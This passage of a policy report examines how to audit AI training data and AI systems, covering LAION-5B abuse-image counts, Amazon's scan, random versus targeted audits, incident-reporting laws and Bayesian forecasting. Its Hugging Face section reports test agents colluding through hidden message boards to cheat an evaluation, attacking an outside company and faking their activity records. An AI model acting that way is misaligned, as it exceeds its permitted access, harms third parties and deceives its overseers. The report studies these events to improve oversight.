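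LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes claims of "many thousands" of such links. But it is an upper bound only on the number of working links to images that LAION's partners already knew about in July 2024. Many of the 2,236 links were probably dead by then, but people who trained models in 2022 had downloaded the images while the links still worked. The count also leaves out images that nobody had yet identified, altered copies that no longer matched an exact fingerprint, and images that vanished before LAION computed the fingerprints. The dataset therefore originally contained at least 2,236 such links, unless many of the matches were wrong.

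LAION also argues that the 1,228 links Thiel had not reported were very likely dead at the time of the audit, because Thiel had used the same information from C3P. But that follows only if Thiel's search reached every working link, which it could not have done at five links a second.

The larger count is 0.38 instances per million images. At that rate, a random sample of a million images would probably contain none. By the rule of three, finding none would give an upper limit of 3 per million, or about 17,500 images in the whole dataset. Thiel was therefore right to use a targeted audit to find out whether there was a problem, though it could not measure the problem's full size.

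### Do closed datasets come from the same source?

The argument for extending Thiel's finding to closed datasets is that developers collect them in the same way. Schuhmann and colleagues wrote that "most of institutions and companies use same crawling procedures" for their closed datasets. They made the remark while discussing privacy and cited no evidence, but they had some indirect support. For example, Google's private ALIGN dataset also paired web images with the descriptions attached to them on web pages.

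Schuhmann and colleagues also trained models on 400 million LAION images and compared them with OpenAI's CLIP models, which were trained on a private collection of the same size. On a standard image recognition test, the smallest LAION model scored 62.9% and its OpenAI counterpart 63.3%. The two collections were therefore about equally useful for that test, but this is very weak evidence about material that makes up less than one image in a million. The collections were also not interchangeable. On a test of unusually difficult images, the largest OpenAI model scored 70.8% and the LAION model 46.5%, a gap that Schuhmann and colleagues could not explain.

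The sources of the abuse images provide better support for the argument. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that these included mainstream social media and popular adult video sites. Thiel explained that platforms usually check images when users upload them. An image can therefore stay online if someone posted it before the platform began checking, or before anyone had added it to the lists of known material. A company that avoided disreputable websites would still have collected some of these images.

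But collecting an image is not the same as training on it. The prevalence in the final dataset is

prevalence in the crawl × (share of abuse images kept / share of all images kept)

The prevalence of abuse images in a training dataset depends on their prevalence in the source and on what the developer removes. A shared source is evidence only about the first. LAION discarded about 90% of the 50 billion images it started with, mostly because their captions did not match them. If another developer started from the same crawl, kept half of all images and removed 99% of the abuse images, the prevalence in its final dataset would be 50 times lower than in the crawl.

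Closed developers may well filter better than LAION did. Large companies have more money and more to lose, and Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have removed practically all of the known images if it had worked with a child safety organisation from the start. *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation republished by The Star, reports that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all search their training data for child sexual abuse material. Google and OpenAI had found and reported possible cases, Anthropic had reported none, and Meta would not say whether it had found any.

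We can infer less about older models from these searches. David Rust-Smith, a data scientist at Thorn, told Bloomberg that companies had only recently begun to scrutinise their training data closely. Models built when developers were using LAION-5B may have had much less protection. Checking images against a list of known material also misses any material not on the list.

Thiel's own view in 2023 was that other image generators probably had the problem "to varying degrees". Thiel expected people to blame open-source AI for the findings, and pointed out that the audit had been possible only because LAION was open about its data. (A later section discusses how audits can penalise openness.)

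### Amazon's scan

Amazon has since released figures on a closed collection, which companies rarely do. During 2025 it scanned images and videos from the public web for known abuse material before using them to train its models. Amazon states that it flagged 1,098,047 items, removed them and reported them to NCMEC, which passes such reports to the police. Human reviewers at Amazon later found that 99.60% of the flagged items were false positives. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) said it had confirmed 4,376 items and retracted the other 1,093,671 reports.

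Only one flag in 251 was therefore correct, partly because Amazon had deliberately set its software to accept loose matches. But if Amazon scanned 5 billion items, the software wrongly flagged only about one harmless item in 4,600. Real abuse images were so rare that even this low error rate produced 250 false flags for each correct one.

Before the review, many people had taken Amazon's reports as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images. NCMEC's reporting form had a single checkbox for "Generative AI", and Amazon ticked it for items found in training data. In July 2025 NCMEC disclosed that it had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, up from 67,000 in all of 2024. About 380,000 of the new reports came from Amazon. The *New York Times* reported in a headline that AI-generated abuse images were "flooding the internet". According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’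 Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the newspaper added a correction the next day, but only to note that the total included attempts to create such images. A press release for a Senate bill later cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate.

In January 2026, Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated images. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, calculated from this that at least 78% of the AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated material. The letter at first described all 380,000 of Amazon's reports from that period as matches to known images of real victims. Pfefferkorn then added an update saying that Amazon had admitted many were false positives, which NCMEC had learned only a week earlier. If the accuracy for the whole year also applied to its first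 half, about 1,500 of the 380,000 reports concerned real abuse images.

Amazon's false positives also don't show that AI-generated abuse material is rare. Amazon submitted 1.1 million of the 1.5 million AI-related reports that NCMEC counted in 2025. The other 400,000 or so came from other companies and the public, and Amazon's false positives can't be used to judge them.

### Comparing Amazon with LAION

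We need to know how many items Amazon scanned to turn its 4,376 confirmed items into a rate, but the company says only "billions". The table shows what the rate would be for three possible totals.

| Items scanned | Confirmed items per million | Compared with 0.38 per million in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 2.2 | 5.7 times as high |
| 5 billion | 0.9 | 2.3 times as high |
| 20 billion | 0.2 | 0.6 times as high |

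The two rates would be equal if Amazon had scanned about 11.4 billion items. We do not know whether it scanned more or fewer, so we cannot say which collection had the higher rate.

Even if we knew the total, the comparison would not be fair, because the two counts measure different things. Amazon accepted loose matches, which presumably caught altered copies that LAION's exact fingerprints missed. It also included videos and could use the longer lists of known images available in 2025. LAION-5B had already been filtered before the count, whereas Amazon counted what its own filter caught. These differences would tend to make Amazon's rate higher even if both had started from the same web pages. Human review would tend to have the opposite effect, because people reviewed Amazon's matches but not all of LAION's.

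The scan does confirm the main prediction of the common-source argument, that a large closed crawl of the public web would contain known abuse images. It is much weaker evidence about what Amazon's models learned from, because the company removed everything it had flagged. How much remained depends on the scan's sensitivity *s*:

known abuse images missed = 4,376 × (1 − *s*)/*s*

If Amazon's detection had a sensitivity of 99%, it would have left about 44 known images in the data. A sensitivity of 90% would have left 486, and 50% would have left as many as Amazon found. Amazon has not published its sensitivity. Its final training data could easily have been cleaner than LAION-5B, as people who trust closed developers' filters would expect.

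Reports from other companies are harder to square with the idea that they all drew on the same source. An NCMEC official told Bloomberg that, apart from Amazon, companies had together made only "a handful of reports" about their training data. If they had all collected similar images and searched them equally well, several should have found thousands. A single report can cover more than one image, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The other companies may have excluded risky websites before downloading anything, or bought data that someone else had already cleaned. They may also have used stricter matching, which produces fewer false positives but misses more true matches.

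### What a random sample adds

A random audit can measure prevalence directly, as long as the failure is common enough to appear in the sample. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) looked for personal information in DataComp CommonPool, an open dataset of 12.8 billion images and captions. The dataset's creators built it as a successor to LAION-5B from the same source, Common Crawl, and say that the two overlap substantially. They also released a random sample of 12.8 million entries, which Hong and colleagues examined. Each entry in the sample stands for about 1,000 in the full dataset.

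To find résumés, the researchers used software to read the text in the images and searched it for terms such as "curriculum vitae". This produced 3,634 images that they could download, of which 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that was not obviously fake. They then looked for each person online and counted only the 168 documents in which at least three details, such as a job title or a university, matched a public profile or news report.

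Multiplying by 1,000 gives an estimate of 168,000 in the full dataset. Allowing for chance, Hong and colleagues put the range at 136,000 to 200,000, which is slightly wider than usual because they corrected for making several estimates at once. The often-quoted "at least 136,000" is the bottom of that range, and it is also conservative because the search missed résumés without the right keywords and excluded real people with no public profile. Counting all 805 documents would give an estimate of about 805,000.

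The estimate for faces came from a smaller sample. CommonPool's download software blurs faces by default, using locations found by a face detection program. Hong and colleagues ran a second program, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. It detected faces in 1,445 images where the first program had found none. The researchers checked all 1,445 and found human faces in 854, drawings in 357 and no face in 234. At that rate, the full dataset would contain about 109 million images with unblurred human faces, with a range of 100 to 119 million. Faces that both programs missed would add to the total. Most of the unblurred faces were very small, however, so it may be hard to identify people from their faces alone.

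Both estimates are fairly precise, even though each rests on a tiny fraction of the dataset, because the entries were chosen at random. Without random selection, finding 168 résumés in 0.1% of the entries would show only that the full dataset contains between 168 and nearly 12.8 billion of them. In a random sample, precision depends mainly on the number of cases found. For *k* cases of something rare, the typical error is about 1/√*k* of the estimate, or 8% for 168 résumés and 3% for 854 faces. The real errors may be somewhat larger, because Hong and colleagues found copies of the same résumé on several websites, and copies are not independent evidence.

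Abuse images are too rare for this approach to work well. At LAION-5B's minimum rate, a random sample of 12.8 million images would contain about five, so the resulting estimate would typically be off by about 45%. An auditor could do better by sampling more heavily where such images are concentrated. LAION's software had marked about 3% of the dataset, or 176 million images, as probably sexual, and LAION reports that this group included the overwhelming majority of the matches. A random sample of 13 million images from this group should contain about 170 matches, and PhotoDNA could check it in a month. A separate sample of the other 97% would set an upper bound on the number of known abuse images there. Unlike Thiel's search, the two samples together would have produced an estimate of prevalence, although only for known images whose links still worked.

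Dead links affect random audits too. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample in April 2025, 21.4% of the links no longer worked, although all of them had worked when the dataset's creators collected the images. People who downloaded CommonPool earlier may therefore hold more personal information than the audit could find.

How far these findings apply to other datasets depends on what caused them. The résumés were on the web before anyone built CommonPool, so any large dataset built from the same web pages probably contains some, unless its developer removed them. LAION-5B has so much in common with CommonPool that it is reasonable to guess it contains résumés at the same rate, about 13 per million images, or roughly 77,000 in total. For a closed dataset, we can safely infer only that it contains résumés, not how many, and only if the developer used a broad crawl without filtering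 out personal documents.

The figure of 100 million unblurred faces depends on CommonPool's face detection program. A dataset of the same size would have far more visible faces with no blurring, and fewer with a better program. The program's failure rate is more useful to other developers. It detected faces in about 25,000 of the 100,000 images and missed them in at least 854 others, so it blurred no faces in at least roughly 3% of the images that contained them. A company that used the same program on similar web images should expect about the same failure rate, whether or not it publishes its dataset.

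Even the findings about the web itself are less reliable for newer datasets. CommonPool's links come from web pages archived between 2014 and 2022, and since 2023 many websites have asked AI companies not to crawl them. Developers also license or buy data and generate it with other models. A company that still trains on the older archives has probably collected the same résumés, but the rate in CommonPool is a poor estimate of the rate in a dataset assembled from other sources in 2026.

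## How should regulators choose audits and act on partial findings?

Thiel's targeted search found abuse images but could not show how common they were, while the random sample of CommonPool could measure prevalence but was mostly harmless images. A regulator with a limited number of auditors faces the same tradeoff, because auditing the systems that look most dangerous catches more failures, but auditing systems at random shows how common failures are.

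A regulator that audits only the systems it suspects are unsafe has trouble noticing when its suspicions are out of date, because its audits will miss new kinds of failure in systems that look safe.

### Two kinds of tax audit

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs both random and targeted audits, as Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) describe in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. The IRS audits about 15,000 tax returns a year for research, drawn at random from groups based on income and claimed tax credits. Auditors check these returns almost line by line, and the IRS uses the results to estimate the "tax gap", the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay. One recent estimate was $441 billion. Its other audits target returns that probably understate the tax due, and they usually examine only specific issues.

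The IRS uses random audits to train the formula that scores returns for risk, which improves its targeted audits. It does not use the targeted audits to estimate how much individuals misreport. Even so, the IRS has been conducting fewer random audits and is under pressure to cut them further. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers and do not focus on known problems.

### Sampling riskier cases more often

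Henderson and colleagues, some of whom work at the IRS, tested whether a single set of audits could serve both purposes. Their method uses a statistical model to predict how much tax each return understates, based on past audits and 500 items from the return. It converts the predictions into risk scores and groups returns with similar scores. It then picks a group at random, with riskier groups more likely to be picked, and selects a return at random from that group, with each return equally likely. It repeats this until the audit budget runs out. The agency can adjust how strongly the method favours risky groups and can set a minimum chance of selection for the safest ones.

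Because the method favours risky returns, a plain average of the audit results would be far too high. Each result therefore counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. For a population of *N* returns, leaving aside some survey weights,

estimated average = (1/*N*) × sum of (result / probability of selection)

Statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, after a 1952 paper. If every return had some chance of selection, the estimator is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero over many repetitions.

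Henderson and colleagues tried this on returns from the IRS's random audits of 2006 to 2014, whose results they already knew. Each year a method could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns. The table compares their method, at two settings, with three simpler ones. Bias is how far the estimates were from the truth on average over 20 repetitions, and spread is the standard deviation of the estimates.

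| Method of selection | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted risk only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest risk, some random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Risk-weighted, favouring revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Risk-weighted, favouring accuracy | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
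| Random only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Purely targeted selection found the most tax, but its estimates, which came from the predictive model trained mostly on risky returns, were off by 16.4% on average. The risk-weighted method found almost as much tax with an average error of only 0.4%, but its estimates varied much more between repetitions. That low average error is partly luck, since with 20 repetitions and a spread of 31%, chance alone would typically produce an average error of about 7%. The mathematical proof that the method is unbiased is a better reason to trust it.

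An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth. The mostly targeted method had the lowest typical error, which combines bias and spread, at about 10%, compared with about 19% for purely targeted selection and 25% for risk-weighted selection at its more accurate setting. A regulator that needs one good guess from 600 audits might therefore prefer a slightly biased method. More audits reduce the spread but not necessarily the bias. With four times as many audits, the risk-weighted method's typical error would fall to about 12%. Henderson and colleagues also argue that many public agencies cannot accept estimates without a guarantee against bias, however accurate those estimates look in a trial.

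### An AI example

Suppose a regulator can audit 40 of the 200 AI systems on a market. A rough risk score, based on complaints and how freely each system can act, marks 50 systems as high-risk. The regulator doesn't know that 40 of these 50 fail, as do 30 of the other 150, for a total of 70. Auditors choose systems at random within each group and catch every failure in the systems they examine.

| High-risk systems audited | Other systems audited | Failing systems caught, on average | Typical error in the estimated total |
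|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 32 | no estimate for the other 150 |
| 35 | 5 | 29 | 27 |
| 25 | 15 | 23 | 15 |
| 10 | 30 | 14 | 11 |

Suppose a regulator oversees 200 systems, 50 of them high-risk, and randomly selects 25 of the high-risk systems and 15 of the others to audit. Each high-risk system has a one in two chance of selection, so each failure found in that group counts as two. Each of the other systems has a one in ten chance, so each failure found there counts as ten. If 40 high-risk systems and 30 others are failing, the auditors will on average catch 20 and 3 of them, which gives the correct total of 40 + 30 = 70. Without the weights, 23 failures in 40 audits would suggest that 115 of the 200 systems fail.

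Moving ten more audits to the high-risk group finds six more failing systems but nearly doubles the error in the estimated total. The error grows because only five audits remain outside that group, and each failing system they find adds 30 to the estimate.

The risk scores can be badly wrong without biasing the estimate, because the regulator set the selection probabilities and knows them exactly. An analyst who reweights existing audits has to guess them from each system's traits. The regulator loses this advantage if some selected developers refuse to be audited, or if auditors replace a difficult system with an easier one.

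### How many random audits are enough?

Catching one failure takes far fewer audits than measuring how common failures are. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calculates how many audits it takes to catch one. Because AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, the paper proposes that their staff regularly explain their own research to independent auditors, without help from AI. A project fails if the people responsible for it do not understand it. The table gives the number of random audits needed to catch one failure, using the same arithmetic as the rule of three.

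| Share of projects that would fail | For a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Bodkin and colleagues mainly want to detect a widespread loss of understanding, and 17 audits a quarter may be enough for that. When failures are less common, they recommend also looking for warning signs, such as a lack of human review.

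These numbers are correct only if audits never miss a failure and projects fail independently. If audits detect only 50% of failures, the three numbers for a 5% failure rate rise to 28, 91 and 182. If each team understands either all of its projects or none of them, and 5% of teams understand none, then 45 audits spread over nine teams are equivalent to only nine tests, and the chance of finding at least one failure falls from 90% to 37%. It would be better to audit one project from each of 45 teams.

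In a very large market, a regulator would need about 200 random audits to measure a failure rate of about 5% to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence. The White House budget office asked federal agencies to meet that margin of error in 2018 when estimating improper payments. In a market of 200 systems, about 100 audits would be enough, but few regulators could audit half of a market.

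### Random selection among a few developers

Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so auditing a random sample of them makes little sense. If there are five companies and a regulator audits one that passes, the share that fail could still be anywhere from 0 to 80%. Auditing all five and choosing at random what to examine inside each would be more useful.

Regulators could sample models. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer may have many versions in use at once, including research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. They use the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and treating it as typical of the company. Drawing at random from the full list of models avoids this, although the regulator may want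 to give internal models with broad permissions a higher chance of selection.

A regulator could also sample deployments, meaning particular customers' uses of a model with their own instructions, tools and safeguards. Sampling them in proportion to use would show what share of the public's use is on failing systems.

Internal records are the most plentiful, and include test runs, transcripts of AI agents at work and the research projects that Bodkin and colleagues want to audit. Bodkin and colleagues recommend drawing some projects at random, perhaps from each part of the company, and choosing others because they are important or look risky. Auditors may drop a chosen project if they find good evidence that staff understand it, but they may not drop a randomly drawn one, because their own judgement would then bias the sample.

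Selecting audits at random requires a complete list of everything that could be audited, and the company usually controls that list. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may not know about training runs or internal uses that a company has not announced. They recommend examining how the company uses its computing hardware, which can reveal activity missing from the list.

### How deep should each audit go?

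A regulator also has to divide its budget between examining more systems and examining each one more thoroughly. Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" in January 2026 to describe how much confidence an audit of an AI company can provide.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | weeks to a few months | queries to several versions of a system, and some internal information | achievable |
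| 2: moderate | at least months | partial access to the inside of key systems, safety documents, staff interviews | expected by mid-2026 |
| 3: high | several years | full access to all models, and authority to pursue any concern | not yet feasible |
| 4: very high | continuous | full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and management | not yet feasible |

They recommend the limited level for advanced AI in general and the moderate level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Audits at these two levels can find honest mistakes but are less likely to detect deliberate deception by the company. Bodkin and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have since committed to letting auditors work inside their companies.

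The levels describe how thoroughly auditors examine a company, not how to choose what to examine. A regulator could give many systems a quick audit and a random subset a deeper one. Suppose quick audits of 40 systems find 10 failures, and deeper audits of 10 systems chosen at random from the 30 that passed find three more. The best estimate is then that 9 of those 30 fail, for a total of 19 out of 40. This lets the regulator estimate how much its quick audits miss from naturally occurring failures, without planting any.

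### The Hugging Face inquiry

The outside investigation of OpenAI's hacking incident in July 2026 illustrates how an audit's terms limit what anyone can infer from it. OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must hack into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag" as proof. The test's creators had accidentally made some tasks impossible. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave each other messages and worked together on ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been looking mainly for information on how the test would score them.

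Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had agreed to answer seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and whether the test itself had contributed. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided free use of its models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

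The investigators established a great deal about what happened on the message board, but the terms of the inquiry excluded the information needed to estimate how common such behaviour is. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from June 26 to July 13, but its own public account describes agents using unauthorised message boards during training since May and breaking into more of OpenAI's infrastructure after July 13. The inquiry also did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how well the company had investigated. The absence of earlier incidents from the report is therefore not evidence that there were none.

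The choice of transcripts also limited the findings. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR questioned how complete that set was, OpenAI searched more broadly for agents that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. These are good evidence about agents that used the board, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the transcripts cannot show how many of the others tried to cheat alone. The investigators also could not test whether the main model would do something worse in other circumstances, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

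METR checked its own data by randomly auditing 100 messages from the board, looking for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. The audit did not cover messages that agents exchanged outside the main board, though METR believes there were few.

The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also taken part in the incident. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that Sol had misled the investigators. A model from another developer might have been more independent, although models from different companies also share many errors.

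The inquiry fell short of even the limited assurance level in some respects, as that level normally involves weeks of work and the ability to query the model. It went further in others, since the investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and read the agents' unedited reasoning. To estimate how common the behaviour was, they would have needed a random sample of agents from all of OpenAI's tests since May.

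### Acting on a finding

Regulators should not rank companies by how many failures auditors have found, because that number also depends on how many audits each company allows. Suppose 5% of one company's systems fail and it allows 90 random audits, while 20% of another's fail and it allows 14. On average, auditors would find 4.5 failing systems at the first company and 2.8 at the second. The ranking would usually rate the second company as safer, even though its systems fail four times as often.

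Such a ranking also gives companies a reason to let auditors see less. METR's investigators worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A regulator can reduce the problem by comparing failure rates only from random audits of similar depth, and by leaving out failures that a company found and disclosed itself.

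US aviation goes further in protecting disclosure. Its system for reporting safety problems shields people who report voluntarily from civil liability and from some penalties, including suspension of their flying certificates, according to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues). Wei and Heim (2025) studied incident reporting in nine industries for *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They note that systems rarely combine learning from incidents with punishing those responsible, because the prospect of a fine discourages voluntary reports, and they suggest separate systems for the two purposes. A regulator can waive the fine for a company that reports a failure and still require the company to fix it.

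When a failure comes from a shared component, the regulator should follow up the finding in every system that uses that component. Many agents share a few underlying models, so one finding could matter to dozens of products. The regulator could tell their developers about the failure and ask them to test for it, without assuming that every product has it. A US government cybersecurity programme offers a precedent, having warned more than 7,600 organisations about vulnerabilities since 2022. Gailmard and colleagues report that these warnings led to the mitigation of more than 3 million vulnerabilities.

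Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter rule for use inside a company. If staff fail to show that they understand a project, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on it until they do. After repeated failures, the responsible unit could not release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. This makes sense for a confirmed failure in a critical component. But if auditors often report failures that don't exist, each mistake will disrupt many products.

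A finding at one company should also create a duty for unaudited companies. After one developer discovers that its agents have escaped a test environment, a regulator could ask every other developer whether and how it has looked for the same problem, and what it found. The regulator could then distinguish companies that found nothing from those that never searched. New York's regulator could not do this for employers with no published audit. Anthropic searched voluntarily after OpenAI's disclosure.

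Companies could delay or refuse to answer. Bodkin and colleagues classify an audit that misses its deadline as "Unable to Assess", which carries the same restrictions as a failure until the audit happens. A regulator could similarly restrict a company that does not respond, but would still record the result as unknown, because refusing an audit does not prove a failure.

### What developers must report

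Current laws rely more on companies' own reports than on audits. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Three of the four kinds of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

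A state official told legislators that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. KQED says the law excludes safety evaluations like OpenAI's, but the law's text excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and ExploitGym was a test of hacking. Some agents also faked parts of their own activity records, which looks like deception. But someone would still have had to conclude that this behaviour made a catastrophe materially more likely.

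With such a high threshold, regulators could infer little from an absence of reports about how many serious incidents occurred. Companies might have had no serious incidents, had some that fell just below the threshold, or ignored the law. The legislator who chairs the relevant committee said in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. From 2027 California will publish an annual anonymised summary of reported incidents, as Fisher Phillips explains. Outsiders probably will not be able to match these incidents with news reports, so they could not use the overlap to estimate how many incidents both sources missed.

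California also came close to requiring audits. A bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required them annually, and according to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of Senate Bill 53 would have required them from 2030. The law as passed instead requires large developers to publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. They must also send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

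Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked California to add rules to the law after the breach. A New York bill was broader from the start. The San Francisco Public Press reports that it would require companies to report incidents that give "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including some in which no one had yet been hurt. In Europe, the AI Act will require companies to report serious incidents to national regulators once that part of the law applies.

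Gailmard and colleagues propose starting with mandatory reports of a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports of everything else. They argue that if the mandatory category is too broad, trivial reports will bury the important ones. The Hugging Face breach suggests that California's definition is too narrow. If it had included unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, it would have covered that breach and the similar incidents at Anthropic, without requiring a report of every strange chatbot reply.

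Even a well-designed reporting system misses incidents, and a regulator needs to know how many. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation authority's reporting systems, which collect reports from many groups of people. Nobody has a similar figure for AI, but random audits could supply one. Suppose auditors examine a random sample of a company's test runs and find 20 reportable incidents, of which the company had reported 5. The company has probably reported about a quarter of all such incidents, so the true number is about four times the number it reported. Because the sample is random, the estimate would hold even if companies mostly report the incidents that are easiest to notice, as long as the auditors miss few.

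Testing models shortly before release would not fill all of these gaps either. Bodkin and colleagues point out that companies use powerful models internally before the public can, and that recent incidents involved models that were not publicly deployed. A government that tested each model only just before release would have been too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach.

### Cost, secrecy and the burden on careful companies

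Audits of advanced AI are expensive, and regulators have little money. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of $10 million in 2024, when Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. METR used about $400,000 of computing in its six days at OpenAI, so computing for 25 similar inquiries would have cost the institute's entire budget. Charging the audited companies would raise more money, but auditors who depend on a company for their income have a reason to please it. A regulator could avoid this by collecting a fee from all developers and assigning the auditors itself.

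Companies also object that auditors could leak trade secrets or private data. This concern is reasonable because, as Goyal and colleagues note, people can extract training data from a model, or copy some of its abilities, just by querying it. One compromise is to offer auditors more queries instead of access to the model's internals, but Goyal and colleagues found experimentally that this does not work for every task. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on company premises under strict confidentiality agreements.

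California lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must keep the full version for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what they removed and why. A similar rule for audit reports would at least let readers see where a conclusion rests on evidence they cannot check.

The main objection specific to random audits is that they burden companies that have done nothing wrong. In Henderson and colleagues' experiment, 53% of random tax audits found less than $200 in unpaid tax. An audit that finds nothing can seem unfair, and some research suggests that it can make people less willing to comply in future. But more than a third of targeted audits also found almost nothing, so they were not much better for honest taxpayers. A regulator can lighten the burden by giving low-risk systems a small chance of selection and starting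 with a quick audit. Careful companies also benefit from random audits, because a clean result is more convincing when the company had no say in whether, when or on which system the audit took place.

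## How should forecasters update on partial audit findings?

Unlike a regulator, a forecaster usually can't order another audit to get better evidence and has to rely on what others have published. That may be a clean audit, a failure at another company, or nothing. Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to work out how much each of these should change a forecast.

### Clean audits, silence and related failures

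Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer's system has a particular failure, which is odds of 3 to 7. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the new evidence is with and without the failure:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence, if the failure is present) / P(evidence, if it is absent)

An audit with a sensitivity of 0.5 and no false positives will come back clean half the time if the failure is present, and every time if it is absent. A clean audit therefore halves the odds of failure, from 3 to 7 (a 30% probability) to 1.5 to 7 (about 18%). With a sensitivity of 0.9, the probability would fall to 4%, and with 0.1, only to 28%.

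If the forecaster thinks sensitivities of 0.2 and 0.8 are equally likely, the estimate after one clean audit is still 18%, because only the average sensitivity matters for a single audit. A second clean audit by the same method lowers it to 13%, compared with 10% if the sensitivity were definitely 0.5, because a poor method would also tend to produce two clean results in a row.

The forecaster should also ask how many audits took place. If a developer commissions three independent audits and publishes one clean result, a failing system has an 87.5% chance of passing at least one of them. The published audit then lowers the probability of failure only from 30% to 27%.

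Suppose the developer publishes nothing. If a developer with the failure stays silent 90% of the time and a sound one 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the probability of the failure rises to 39%. The size of this update depends heavily on how often sound developers stay silent. If they stayed silent only 10% of the time, silence would raise the probability to 79%, as in the economists' argument that silence reveals bad news. If they stayed silent 85% of the time, it would rise only to 31%.

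The more common silence is, the less it can raise the probability of failure. The probability after silence cannot exceed the original probability divided by the share of developers that stay silent. Developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index. If the same share applied here, silence could raise an original probability of 30% to at most 36%, even if every failing developer stayed silent.

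A failure at a similar developer is harder to interpret, because its value depends on the correlation *r* between the two developers' results. If both started at 30%, the new forecast is

0.3 + *r* × (*π* − 0.3)

where *π* is the probability, after the audit, that the similar developer's system has the failure. A confirmed failure makes *π* equal to 1, and a clean audit with a sensitivity of 0.5 makes it 0.18.

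| Correlation between the developers | Forecast after a failure at the similar developer | Forecast after a clean audit there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 44% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 24% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 19% |

A forecaster who is unsure of the correlation can average the possible values, weighted by how likely each seems. If 0 and 0.8 seem equally likely, a failure at the similar developer raises the forecast to 58%. But the table assumes that the forecaster chose the similar developer before knowing its result. If auditors examined ten similar developers and only the one failure made the news, the forecast should also reflect the nine clean results.

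### Forecasting failures or forecasting reports

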